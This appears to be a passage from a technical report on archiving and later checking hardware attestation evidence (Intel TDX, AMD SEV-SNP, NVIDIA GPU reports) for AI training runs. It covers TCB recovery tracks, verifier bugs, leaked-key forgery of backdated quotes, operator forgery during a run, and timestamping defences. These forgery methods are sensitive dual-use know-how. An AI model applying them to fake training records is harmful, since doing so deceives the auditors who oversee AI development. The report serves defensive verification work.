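The delay gives operators time to patch. If every unpatched machine became OutOfDate on the day of disclosure, a service that accepted only UpToDate machines could lose a large share of its users at once. But Intel says its own hosted verifier applies a new recovery as soon as it is released. Cloud companies need time to patch their fleets, so statuses other than UpToDate are relatively common in the following weeks. Someone who verifies the same quote locally with the default collateral may get a better verdict than Intel's service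 gives.

A relying party can set its own grace period instead. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an OutOfDate machine until seven months after its TCB date. The policy checks that date against the current time, so an auditor who applies it to an archived result in 2038 will get a rejection unless they substitute the date of the training run.

Several recoveries can fall within one twelve-month delay. In January 2026, for example, the early track was at recovery 20 and the standard track at 18, and neither suited an operator who had patched for 19. As Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel now addresses this by letting a verifier request collateral by its TCB evaluation data number, the counter that Intel raises with each recovery, as long as the number lies between those of the two tracks.

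Once the standard track has moved past a recovery number, Intel's service returns the error "410 Gone" for requests for that recovery's collateral. This happened to recovery 19 on 12 August 2026 and will happen to recovery 20 on 10 February 2027. After that, a checker has to rely on saved copies. An operator who saves only the default download will have a list about a year behind Intel's latest, so the archive should include both tracks for the whole run.

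The tracks also differ for processors past their End of Servicing Lifetime date. Intel says the next recovery adds the code INTEL-DOC-10001 to their TCB info, but this schedule applies to the early track or the newest evaluation number. On the standard track, the same processor could stay UpToDate for another year. Someone checking the evidence later can see from the code that retirement is at least one reason for a poor status.

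### Telling new collateral from old

Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, an article from the confidential-computing company Fortanix, describes a security problem with the two tracks. A cloud provider that has not installed the latest fixes can give its customer the older TCB info, which is validly signed by Intel and has not expired, and the customer's verifier will report UpToDate. This mattered little when the valid editions were at most six weeks apart. But Intel extended the overlap to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months for the November 2024 one, which let a provider leave a published flaw unpatched for a year without the customer noticing.

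TCB info contains an evaluation data number (12 in Intel's sample from 2022), but a verifier that sees number 17 can't tell from that alone whether Intel has published number 18. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers with the date of each recovery. A verifier can compare the number in its TCB info with that list and apply its own rule, such as rejecting collateral more than one recovery behind.

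A dishonest provider could still supply an old copy of the list, but the list in Intel's sample expires after 30 days, so an old copy would hide a new recovery for about a month instead of a year.

The list belongs in the archive as well. Suppose a developer files a quote from March 2028 with TCB info that rates it UpToDate. The signature and dates on the TCB info show that Intel issued it and that it was valid that month, but only the list shows whether Intel had already published stricter TCB info.

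### Patching during a training run

The operator of a run that lasts for months may have to install a fix partway through. Whether the run must stop for this depends on which component Intel has fixed.

| Component | What the operator does | Can the virtual machines keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | Loads a new module | Yes, if the host software supports TD-preserving updates; otherwise the machine needs a warm reset |
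| Microcode that the operating system can load | Loads it on the running machine | Yes, on the same condition |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Installs a new BIOS and reboots | No |
| Intel's signed start-up modules in the BIOS | Installs a new BIOS and does a cold reset | No |
| Intel's own SGX enclaves | Updates and reloads the enclave | Yes, no reset needed |

A TD-preserving update replaces the TDX module without shutting down the confidential virtual machines that run on it. Support for it is worth checking before a run starts. With it, the operator of a run on 5th generation Xeons could have installed the fix for recovery 21 in February 2026 and continued training. Recovery 20 required a reboot of every machine of this kind, because one of its fixes was microcode that only a new BIOS could load.

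A reboot doesn't have to ruin a training run, because training software normally saves checkpoints it can resume from. But it leaves a gap in the evidence, so the operator should put the checkpoint's hash in a quote before the shutdown and attest after the restart that training resumed from a checkpoint with that hash. Otherwise a later checker can't rule out that someone replaced the checkpoint during the interruption.

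When an update keeps the virtual machines running, a single training run can span two versions. If the operator installs the update in the third month, a quote from the sixth month shows the new version, even though the first two months of training took place on the old one. The operator needs one quote immediately before the update and another immediately after it to show which part of the run each version covers.

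Quotes can also lag behind a machine's actual protection. Intel notes that a fix to Trusted Execution Technology, which checks how a machine starts up, can take effect without a reset but appears in attestation only after a cold reset. Installing the fix also destroys all running virtual machines. Operators should therefore keep their maintenance records, although these rely on the developer's or cloud provider's word and are weaker evidence than a signature from the chip.

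### Errors in Intel's verdicts

According to Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel's early collateral for recovery 19 in mid-May 2025 was "over-enforcing" a fix. It required machines to have microcode from a new BIOS to get the best status, although microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. An operator could therefore install the fix correctly and still get an unfavourable verdict. Intel scheduled an 8 August correction for three processor families and promised one for the others later.

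The three families support SGX but not TDX, so this mistake would not have affected a TDX training run. However, the June 2025 collateral and the corrected collateral from that August apparently both had evaluation number 19, so the number alone does not identify an edition. An archivist needs to keep each file with its issue date, and a checker who gets OutOfDate from collateral from the time of the attestation should find out whether Intel later corrected it.

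Even then, the corrected TCB info may not be enough. Intel told operators to get new chip certificates as well as new TCB info. A quote from June 2025 contains the old chip certificate, and a verifier compares the versions in that certificate with those in the TCB info. The quote might therefore remain OutOfDate, and the checker would have to use Intel's notice to explain the discrepancy.

The other error was in Intel's quote verification library and lasted about a year. The library returns a status and the numbers of the security advisories that explain it. After recovery 18, Intel found that the library left out advisories recorded in the separate list of TDX modules. In Intel's example, a user saw five advisory numbers instead of seven. The status was correct. The error was still there at recovery 20, when up to three advisories could be missing.

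As a stopgap, Intel copied the missing numbers into another part of the TCB info, where the library would find them. This helped only in some cases, which Intel sets out for recovery 20:

| TDX module | Rest of the platform | Advisory list without the workaround | Advisory list with the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Up to date | Correct | Correct |
| Out of date | Up to date | Incomplete | Incomplete |
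| Up to date | Out of date | Correct | Contains duplicates |
| Out of date | Out of date | Incomplete | Correct |

Missing advisory numbers are more serious than duplicates because they can change a decision. Another of Intel's sample policies rejects a machine if any advisory from a chosen set applies to it. If the library omits that advisory, the policy accepts the machine. The workaround made no difference for a machine with an old TDX module on an otherwise current platform. This combination is likely when an operator has updated the BIOS but not the module.

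Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, released in late 2025. An auditor who has the original quote and TCB info can run the fixed version to recover the complete list of advisories. Someone who kept only the faulty library's result can't tell from it that any advisories are missing. This is an exception to the practice of using the verifier version from the time of the run, because the old version shows what the relying party saw but not all the advisories that applied.

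### AMD: versions in the signing key

AMD ties the firmware version to the key that signs the report, instead of publishing a signed list of statuses as Intel does. On its Milan processors the version consists of four numbers, one each for the security processor's boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The security processor, a small separate processor that manages SEV-SNP, derives the signing key from these four numbers and a secret unique to the chip. AMD then issues a certificate for the corresponding public key.

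Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. During an update, the host can therefore continue to report the old version until it has the new certificates. A checker can conclude that the firmware was at least as new as the reported version, barring a flaw that exposes the key.

AMD describes its fixes in security bulletins, and each relying party decides which versions to accept. An AMD report therefore becomes OutOfDate when the relying party reads a bulletin and raises its minimum version, not when AMD publishes a new signed file. A checker making a contemporaneous appraisal of a 2028 report needs the bulletins published by then and the minimum versions the relying party had set. Both should be archived with proof of their dates, because a developer could otherwise write a minimum afterwards that the report would meet.

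### NVIDIA: withdrawn reference values

For NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier checks a driver or firmware version against its RIM, and NVIDIA can withdraw a version by revoking the certificate used to sign that RIM. A GPU report from that version will still have a valid signature and match the RIM's measurements, but the verifier will find the revocation when it checks the certificate's status.

The status may also be "certificate hold", which under RFC 5280 is a suspension that the issuer can later lift or turn into a permanent revocation. NVIDIA's local verifier normally rejects a RIM whose certificate is on hold, but has an option to continue anyway. Two people can therefore run the same software on the same GPU report and get opposite verdicts, so the archive should record which options the verifier used.

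A past hold can also be missing from later status responses. If NVIDIA suspends a certificate in March 2028 and reinstates it in May, a status response from June will again be "good". The daily responses saved during the run may be the only evidence that the certificate was on hold in April.

GPU attestation can also fail when nothing is insecure. NVIDIA describes a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses in the chip during diagnostics. The GPU still works normally, but the fuses affect the measurements in its attestation report, and drivers before version 550.127.05 did not accept the change as legitimate. With those drivers, a repaired GPU failed attestation with a measurement mismatch.

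NVIDIA advises installing a newer driver, which helps only with future reports. An archived report from one of the old drivers will produce the same mismatch every time it is checked. According to the advisory, a repair can cause this mismatch, but that does not show that a repair caused it on a particular GPU. Tampering could also produce a mismatch. To make the repair explanation checkable, the operator can file the repair record with the GPU's identity and, if possible, a second report from the same GPU under a newer driver. A passing second report would support the repair as the cause, though it cannot prove what state the GPU was in when it signed the first.

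## What leaked keys and late-discovered flaws do to old evidence

An OutOfDate status after a TCB recovery means a machine had a flaw, but does not show how much of its old evidence is in doubt. The record of a run is as accurate as before if the flaw let an attacker read training data, but if it leaked the signing key, anyone who obtained that key could have forged the quote. A checker has to read the advisories behind the status and work out what each flaw would have let an attacker do.

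### What an attacker gains

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, surveyed the published attacks on SGX and sorted them by whether they let an attacker learn secrets or tamper with protected data. For archived evidence, attestation keys need a category of their own, because someone who learns that particular secret can forge evidence. That makes three categories: key leaks, tampering flaws and data leaks.

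An attacker with a leaked key can sign false evidence on any computer. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted attestation keys from SGX machines that lacked security patches. They then ran protected programs in an emulator with no SGX protection, and the programs still passed remote attestation.

A tampering flaw leaves the key secret and the chip still signing as usual, but what it signs may be false. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) disclosed such a flaw in September 2026. An attacker with brief physical access to an Intel TDX server can start a virtual machine that contains a backdoor and give it the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The TDX module then returns a valid report with the false measurement, and an auditor who compared that measurement with the archived training image would find a match. The same attack can switch another customer's running virtual machine into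 debug mode, read its memory and restore the original settings, leaving its attestation status unchanged.

Attackers can exploit some tampering flaws using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) mentions CacheWarp, which lets a malicious host corrupt the computation of a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor by returning part of the machine to an earlier state. AMD has since released updates with higher version numbers.

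TDXRay lets the host reconstruct, word for word, the prompts that users send to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine, without breaking the encryption. Intel lists a bulletin on it dated 2 April 2026. A data leak like this during a training run could be serious for the people whose data it exposed, but the hashes in the quote would still be correct.

A flaw that leaks memory can also let an attacker forge evidence if the memory held a signing key. *Poster*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues of their TEE.fail attack, describes extracting a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's own attestation key was not involved. If training software keeps a key in memory to sign its own statements about inputs and outputs, an attacker who reads that memory can forge those statements. The archive should therefore list the keys that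 the training software held and what each one signed.

### Signing a quote for a past date

An attacker can alter a training run only while it is in progress, so a tampering flaw that nobody knew about until 2031 cannot have harmed a run in 2028. A leaked key is more dangerous to an archive because whoever holds it can also forge attestations for past runs.

Suppose someone obtains a machine's key in 2034. They can fill in the firmware versions and image measurement from March 2028, add the hash of any model, and sign. The 2028 certificates are easy to find because every old quote from the machine contains its chip certificate. The result matches a real 2028 quote in every field that a verifier checks. Only the signing time differs, and a quote contains no trustworthy date.

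An attacker can also use a tampering flaw like DDRop's to produce backdated evidence. The attacker starts a rogue virtual machine in 2034, gives it the measurement of the 2028 training image, and files the resulting quote under 2028. The attack requires a machine that can still report 2028 firmware versions.

Proof of existence, for example from a timestamp authority, protects a quote against both. Let *t* be the earliest date by which the checker can prove that the quote existed, and *L* the date on which the key first leaked. The quote is safe from forgery with the leaked key only if

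t < L

If *t* is later than *L*, the quote may still be genuine, but its signature can no longer show it.

A checker can establish *t* by planning ahead. *L* is much harder to find, because a thief has no reason to announce the theft. The public learns only when researchers disclose the flaw, and by then other people have known about it for some time:

first possible leak ≤ report to the vendor ≤ public disclosure

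It would be a mistake to compare *t* with the disclosure date and stop there. Suppose researchers report a key leak to a vendor in April 2031 and publish it in October 2031. For a quote that claims to come from March 2028, the checker's position depends on *t*:

| Quote provably existed by | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|
| April 2028 | A forger would have needed the key three years before the researchers' report |
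| June 2031 | The researchers and the vendor already knew of the flaw, so a forgery was possible |
| December 2031 | Anyone who had read the publication and had access to a suitable machine could have forged it |
| The day of the check, in 2038 | The forger could have signed it that morning |

### How long a flaw stays secret

The Downfall flaw in Intel processors stayed under embargo for almost a year after Moghimi reported it to Intel on 24 August 2022 (Moghimi 2023, *Downfall*). It exposed data from other programs on the same processor core, and SGX was among the affected technologies. The affected chips are older than the servers that run TDX, so Downfall is relevant here as an example of how long a known flaw can stay unpublished.

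More recent disclosures were faster. The TEE.fail researchers reported the attack to Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Shen and Qin made separate reports of MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, the two parts of their attack on AMD's Milan processors.

| Attack | Report to the vendor | Public disclosure | Gap |
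|---|---|---|---|
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 | August 2023 | Almost a year |
| TEE.fail | April 2025 (Intel) | 28 October 2025 | About six months |
| MilanLaunchy | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | About four months |
| BadFuse | 8 April 2026 | May 2026 | About a month |

Someone may have known about Downfall before it was reported to the vendor. Moghimi puts the exposure at nine years or more because the affected chips had been around since 2014. Moghimi took two weeks to build a working attack that stole encryption keys, so another skilled person could have done the same earlier. Such an attack would have been hard to notice because it looks mostly like an ordinary program. The lack of reported thefts before 2022 is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

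The key could have leaked as early as the day the flawed chip went on sale, so no attestation would be safe if the checker used the first possible leak as the cutoff. In practice, the checker has to use judgement. A quote proven to exist three years before the flaw was reported to the vendor is much safer than one proven to exist only a month before, but the longer margin makes forgery unlikely and doesn't rule it out.

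Keys can also leak after a flaw is disclosed but before machines are patched. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six well-known SGX flaws across six motherboard makers and found that the makers took about 52 days to offer updates for half of their products. Operators then had to install the updates, often by hand. An attacker who took a key during that period could still use it after the operator patched the machine. A checker therefore needs each machine's patch date as well as the disclosure date, and the operator's maintenance records may be the only source for the patch date.

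### Whether a patch retires the old keys

AMD and Intel tie a machine's signing key to its firmware version, but on AMD's Milan processors, newer firmware can still derive the older keys. A patch therefore doesn't retire the old key on these processors, and a thief who broke into a patched machine in 2034 might still be able to sign a quote for 2028.

Shen and Qin describe how this works. Each processor has a secret root seed, and version numbers for each firmware layer run from 0 to 255. Starting from the root seed, S₂₅₅, the start-up code repeatedly computes

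Sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Sᵢ)

until it reaches the number of the installed version. It erases the seeds above that number and passes on what later firmware needs to compute the seeds below it. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the derivation works only towards older versions.

Suppose one layer of a machine was at version 10 during a run in 2028 and is at version 14 in 2034. Someone who obtains the seed for version 14 can get the seed for version 10 by hashing it four times. If the other layers' versions also match, they can sign a report that looks as if it came from the 2028 firmware. So although patching protects new evidence from flaws in old firmware, a flaw in new firmware can still compromise old evidence. The risk lasts as long as the processor does, including after the operator sells it.

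The situation is worse for Milan, because Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using only software, which let them forge reports for every firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host and its firmware, which a server's operator has.

When BadFuse was reported to AMD, the company replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had published in 2021. That reply is inadequate for anyone holding old evidence. AMD had relied on the versioned keys to contain the 2021 flaw, since a machine running the flawed firmware could not produce keys for fixed versions, but the root seed lets such a machine produce them.

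Shen and Qin cite work from 2021 in which Buhren and colleagues showed how to extract these seeds with physical equipment, on processors up to Milan's generation. If the operator is a suspect, *L* for a Milan report could be as early as 2021, in which case a timestamp from 2023 would be too late.

Intel's documents are less explicit about old keys. *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the chip's certification key (PCK) as unique to the machine and its TCB. Intel says its certificate service returns the certificate for the best TCB level that the machine's patches qualify for. If the machine has newer versions than that level requires, it has to sign with the key for the lower level to use the certificate. This implies that patched Intel machines can also derive older keys. That is an inference, but an archivist would be wise to assume it is true.

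When an operator registers a server with more than one processor, Intel also stores the machine's root keys and later uses them to derive the public half of each new PCK. Anyone who stole the root keys from Intel could presumably derive the private half too. Operators can choose a policy under which Intel discards the root keys immediately, and the CachedKeys flag in the chip certificate is then set to false. A checker can read that flag in an archived quote years later.

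### Keys from fully updated machines

An attacker with physical access to a machine can forge its evidence even when every patch is installed. Chuang and colleagues showed this in October 2025 by extracting PCKs from Intel machines with the status UpToDate, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key they could sign any TDX quote. One of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

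Researchers who could forge TDX quotes also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running workloads with no hardware protection. An archived GPU report is therefore not independent evidence of the run. If the TDX quote is forged, a valid GPU report may show only that a genuine GPU signed a report on some machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected and says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these technologies are supposed to guard against.

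The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings and mainly fears malicious software. It is much less useful to an auditor who suspects the machines' operator. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, has the same gap because it excludes physical attacks, including GPU swapping, from its threat model.

No TCB recovery can remove this weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update cannot change the part of the processor responsible, so a new TCB info has no fixed version to require. An affected machine can therefore stay UpToDate. Someone making a hindsight appraisal has to read the published research on the processor as well as check Intel's statuses.

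### Intel's revocation, and old lists

Intel can still revoke the certificate of an individual machine whose key has leaked. It did so in November 2025, after the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that the bot's quotes would fail verification, and asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November.

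A verifier checks whether a certificate is revoked by looking for its serial number in its copy of the revocation list. If Intel issued that copy before it revoked the certificate, the number is missing, and the rest of the quote passes because the key is real. The bot came with a sample verification tool that contained an older copy of the list, so the forgeries would continue to pass in that tool.

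Downloading the revocation list again solves the problem for a live check but not for an archive, because a contemporaneous appraisal deliberately uses the old list. A forger who still has the bot's key in 2034 could sign a quote, claim that it dates from October 2025, and supply Intel's real revocation list and TCB info from that month. An auditor who sets the verification date to October 2025 would see every check pass.

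Checking against the newest list would expose the forgery, but it would also reject any honest quotes that the same machine signed before the leak. The auditor therefore needs both lists and a proof of existence for the quote. If the certificate is on the later list, the auditor can accept the quote only if *t* is before the leak. An issuer can also state a past date from which it considers a key unsafe, which would help the auditor estimate *L*.

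Revocation also works only for leaks Intel learns about. The bot made this one public, but a forger who used a stolen key once, to file a false training record, would give Intel nothing to act on. A certificate's absence from every revocation list is therefore some evidence against widespread misuse, but very little evidence against a single careful forgery.

### The root key from an older Intel chip

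On 31 March 2026, Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, announced the extraction of a "Global Wrapping Key" from an Intel Gemini Lake processor. According to Intel (2026), this key decrypts each device's own SGX key. In its bulletin, Intel calls the disclosure "potential" and says that the researcher had physical access to the machines, which lacked security updates and were incorrectly configured.

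The finding has little direct bearing on training records. Gemini Lake chips are Pentium Silver and Celeron models for inexpensive computers. Intel says the issue affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX.

The line of research behind the 2026 announcement had already produced an SGX key in 2024. Intel (2024) pointed out that the key was encrypted and that someone would have to break the encryption before misusing it. The 2026 announcement concerns the key that removes this encryption, so Intel's reassurance held for about nineteen months. If the file contains a vendor's statement that a leak was harmless, an auditor should check whether later work has made it out of date.

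Intel made what it called "informational changes" to its attestation service, which now refers to a security advisory for one of the two affected chip versions. These changes would also be easy to miss for someone who reads the status but not the advisories.

### If the operator forged the record during the run

The cases so far assume that the forger acts after the training run. But the developer usually has the most to gain from a false training record, and may also operate the machines. A developer who knew of a secret flaw could have taken the keys from its own servers in 2027, forged quotes throughout 2028 and had each one timestamped on the day it was forged. Every timestamp would be correct, so comparing dates could not expose the forgeries.

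Nonces would not help either. Even if an auditor sent the developer an unpredictable number every week of the run, someone with the key could immediately sign a false quote that includes it. TEE.fail makes this objection hard to dismiss, because fully updated machines were vulnerable before the attack was announced, and an operator has undisturbed access to its own servers.

Evidence about who could reach the hardware would help. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, until the hardware improves, checking which organisation manages a machine is an indirect but effective defence, because the attacks require someone to install a device in it. A developer that rents machines from a large cloud company would need help from someone with access to that company's guarded buildings to do this. The essay from Ritual's employee similarly argues that several people would have to know about such an attack,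 and any of them might talk.

A quote does not normally show where the machine was. Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, and according to the essay, anyone could run it in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular hardware identity. The essay describes the scheme as optional and its tools as unreleased. The endorsement would also add little if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer would be vouching for itself.

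In that case, confirmation has to come from an outside source. An alliance called Proof of Cloud uses people to confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. They have to check processors one by one, which would be slow for a training cluster with thousands of machines. The alliance also plans an automated level but has not yet deployed it. That level would be based on the research paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which describes how to link a quote to a separate security chip (a TPM) in the provider's machine.

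Custody also has to begin early enough. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could take a key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor, and use it later. Elod asks whether reprovisioning the machine, auditing it physically and locking it up would restore trust. This plan has some basis, since according to the Ritual essay, an SGX factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates ownership endorsements of the old one.

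An outside inspector could therefore do the following:

- Before the run, watch the reset, examine the machines and seal them.
- Record the identity of every processor in a signed and dated list, so that a later checker can reject quotes from any other chip.
- During the run, make unannounced visits and check the seals.
- At the end, inspect the machines again before anyone opens them.

The visits during the run matter because a DDRop device has to be in the server during the attack, where an inspector could find it. A stolen key leaves nothing in the machine, so only an unbroken record of custody from the reset onwards can make such theft unlikely. De Meulemeester and colleagues also name supply-chain tampering and government-compelled access as ways to reach the hardware. The examination before the run might catch the tampering. Seals would show that someone had forced the server open but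 could not prevent it.

Locked cabinets don't prevent an attack like BadFuse, because the operator can carry it out through the server's ordinary management software. For machines known to be vulnerable to such an attack, the inspector would also have to control firmware changes and restarts, or the developer would have to use other hardware.

Another kind of witness repeats the computation. The Ritual essay observes that when several operators run the same workload, a single honest one is enough to reveal a false result. Repeating a six-month training run would cost too much, but an outside operator could retrain a few randomly chosen stretches between archived checkpoints and compare the results with the archive. This requires the original data, the exact software and settings, and an agreed tolerance for small numerical differences between GPU runs. A match is evidence that the declared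 data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next in the retrained stretches, even if every attestation key from the original run has leaked.

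## Proving when evidence existed: timestamps and their renewal

To rule out a later forgery with a leaked key, a checker needs proof that a quote from March 2028 existed before the leak. A date supplied by the developer isn't enough. NIST (2009), the US standards institute, pointed out that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader has reason to trust that time.

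A timestamp authority can provide that reason. It is an outside service that receives a hash and signs a statement containing the hash and the current time. The signed statement is a timestamp token.

### How a timestamp works

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual protocol, better known as RFC 3161. For a single quote it works like this:

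1. The operator hashes the complete quote file, including the chip's signature.
2. The operator sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a nonce.
3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the quote.
4. The authority signs a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number, the nonce and an identifier for the policy it works under. It uses a key reserved for timestamps.
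5. The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce straight away, and confirms that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.

The hash has to cover the chip's signature as well as the rest of the quote. Otherwise a developer could write a false, unsigned quote in 2028, get a token for it, and add the signature in 2034 with a stolen key.

By default, the authority leaves its own certificate out of the token. An operator building an archive should ask for the certificate, since the authority may have closed by 2038.

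To check an archived quote later, a verifier hashes it, confirms that the token contains the same hash, and verifies the authority's signature. The verifier then tests the chip's certificate against the date in the token instead of today's date. If the token is dated 15 March 2028, the certificate must have been valid on that day, and any revocation by Intel must have come later. A certificate that expired in 2035 therefore doesn't fail the check because of its expiry.

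If a key has leaked, the token must predate the leak, not just the revocation. Adams and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a policy give signers a fixed period to report a stolen key. Nobody should treat a signature as final until that period has passed.

A token can also give the accuracy of its time. If it gives 14:00:00 with an accuracy of one second, the quote existed by 14:00:01.

RFC 3161 sets no overall security requirements for timestamping authorities. Each authority publishes its policy, and customers decide whether it is good enough. NIST had its own guidance on establishing when a digital signature was made, but withdrew it in July 2025. NIST (2025) had proposed the withdrawal because the latest editions of two outside standards, ANSI X9.95 and ISO/IEC 18014, were more relevant and comprehensive.

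If a timestamp authority's key leaks, whoever obtains it can backdate tokens, so a checker can't trust any token signed with that key. The authority's own record of the tokens it issued may help to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones. A token from a second authority is better protection because the operator can get one at the start, without relying on anybody's records.

An authority also revokes its certificate when it retires a key that has not leaked. Tokens made before the revocation remain valid if the revocation list gives a harmless reason, such as "superseded". If the list gives no reason, RFC 3161 treats every token made with the key as invalid. An archive should therefore include the revocation list that shows the reason.

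### One token for thousands of quotes

A large training run can produce thousands of quotes an hour, and requesting a token for each would be wasteful. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, known as RFC 4998, by Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), uses a hash tree to cover them all with one token. With H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, a tree for four quotes looks like this:

a = H(Q₁), b = H(Q₂), c = H(Q₃), d = H(Q₄)

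e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(e ‖ f)

The operator gets a timestamp for the root only. To prove later that Q₃ existed, the operator supplies Q₃, the hashes d and e, and the token. The checker computes

c = H(Q₃), then f = H(c ‖ d), then H(e ‖ f)

and compares the outcome with the root in the token. Changing one bit of Q₃ would change c, f and the root. The checker doesn't need the other three quotes, so the developer can keep them confidential, and losing one of them does no harm to the proof for Q₃. RFC 4998 also sorts each pair of hashes by value before joining them, which saves recording which one goes on the left.

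The proof for each quote grows slowly with the number of quotes. If 1,000 machines each produce a quote every hour, each proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. An operator would need 4,368 tokens for nearly 4.4 million quotes over the 182 days from January to June 2028.

One token a day would reduce this to 182, but a quote signed at 1 a.m. would have no proof of existence until midnight. That delay hardly matters if a key leaks years later, but it could matter in a dispute about whether a machine had a patch on a particular day. A longer wait also gives a dishonest operator more time to replace a quote. Adams and colleagues recommend getting the timestamp within minutes or hours of the signature.

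Several files can also share a place in the tree. An operator could group a quote with its event log, GPU reports and collateral, and a checker could later confirm that the group contained exactly those files.

A hash tree can't prove that the operator included every quote. A developer could prepare two versions of a training record, get timestamp tokens for both, and show an auditor only the better one. The auditor couldn't detect this from the tokens, because RFC 3161 forbids the timestamping authority to identify the customer in them. A public log of the roots would make it harder to hide a second version.

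### Not before, and not after

A timestamp sets a latest possible date for a quote. For an earliest possible date, the operator can put a public value that nobody could have predicted into the quote, in the place where a live check would have a nonce. If the value first became public at time T₁ and the authority issued the token at T₂, then

T₁ < time of signing < T₂

apart from small errors in the two clocks.

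The operator can use a timestamp token as the public value, since nobody without the authority's key could have computed the token's signature in advance. Suppose the operator gets a token at 09:00 for the previous hour's quotes. Every quote in the next hour includes a hash of that token, and another token at 10:00 covers those quotes. The chip must then have signed them between 09:00 and 10:00.

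An IETF draft, *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and colleagues, 2026), would standardise shared values of this kind. It describes a central service, the "Epoch Bell", that sends all parties a marker at intervals. A marker can be an RFC 3161 token or a value similar to a nonce. Markers are meant to show that a message is fresh without relying on the recipient's clock, but a marker inside an archived quote would also establish the earliest date the quote could have been made.

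The two limits protect against different kinds of cheating:

| What the cheat does | Does the public value expose it? | Does the timestamp expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a stock of quotes in January and presents them as the weekly quotes for the whole run | Yes | No |
| Signs a quote in 2034 with a leaked key and dates it March 2028 | No | Yes |
| Forges quotes during the run and gets a timestamp for each at once | No | No |

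Putting a dated public value in a quote doesn't prevent forgery with a leaked key, because old values remain public. A forger in 2034 can look up the value for 15 March 2028 and include it in a quote signed with that key. The value shows only that the quote was signed after 15 March 2028, which is true of the forgery. But the forger can't get a timestamp token dated March 2028 unless the timestamping authority's clock was wrong, its key has leaked or it is willing to backdate the token.

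An operator who can use only the timestamp or the public value should therefore choose the timestamp. The public value is still worth adding, because without it a developer could generate spare quotes with approved software in January, save them, and present them in May while training with different software.

### Tying a TPM's clock to the outside world

A TPM, the separate security chip in many servers, has a counter that starts at zero on each boot and rises at a steady rate. It shows how long the machine has been running but not the date. Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, connect the counter to the calendar with a method called TUDA:

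1. The TPM signs its current counter reading.
2. The machine sends a hash of the signed reading to a timestamp authority and receives a token.
3. The TPM signs another counter reading together with a hash of the token.

The authority must have issued the token between the two readings. Suppose the counter stood at 100.0 seconds before the exchange and 100.4 seconds after it, and the token gives the time as 12:00:00. If the TPM later signs attestation evidence when the counter stands at 3,700.0 seconds, the time of signing lies between

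12:00:00 + (3,700.0 − 100.4) seconds = 12:59:59.6

and

12:00:00 + (3,700.0 − 100.0) seconds = 13:00:00.0

with some allowance for drift in the counter.

With TUDA, the verifier doesn't have to send a challenge, or even exist yet, when the machine attests. The machine can attest on its own schedule and log the results. Fuchs and colleagues suggest about one attestation a minute for an audit log. After a reboot the counter restarts at zero, so the machine has to repeat the exchange with the authority.

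Fuchs and colleagues aim for "forward authenticity", which means that the later theft of a long-term key should not cast doubt on evidence from before the theft. The counter readings are not enough for this, because the authority's token covers the first reading but not the evidence the TPM signs an hour later. Someone who stole the TPM's key in 2034 could take a real exchange from 2028 and sign new evidence with a matching counter reading. Their definition requires someone to record the evidence promptly, long before the key is likely to leak, but that record needs its own timestamp to satisfy a stranger years later.

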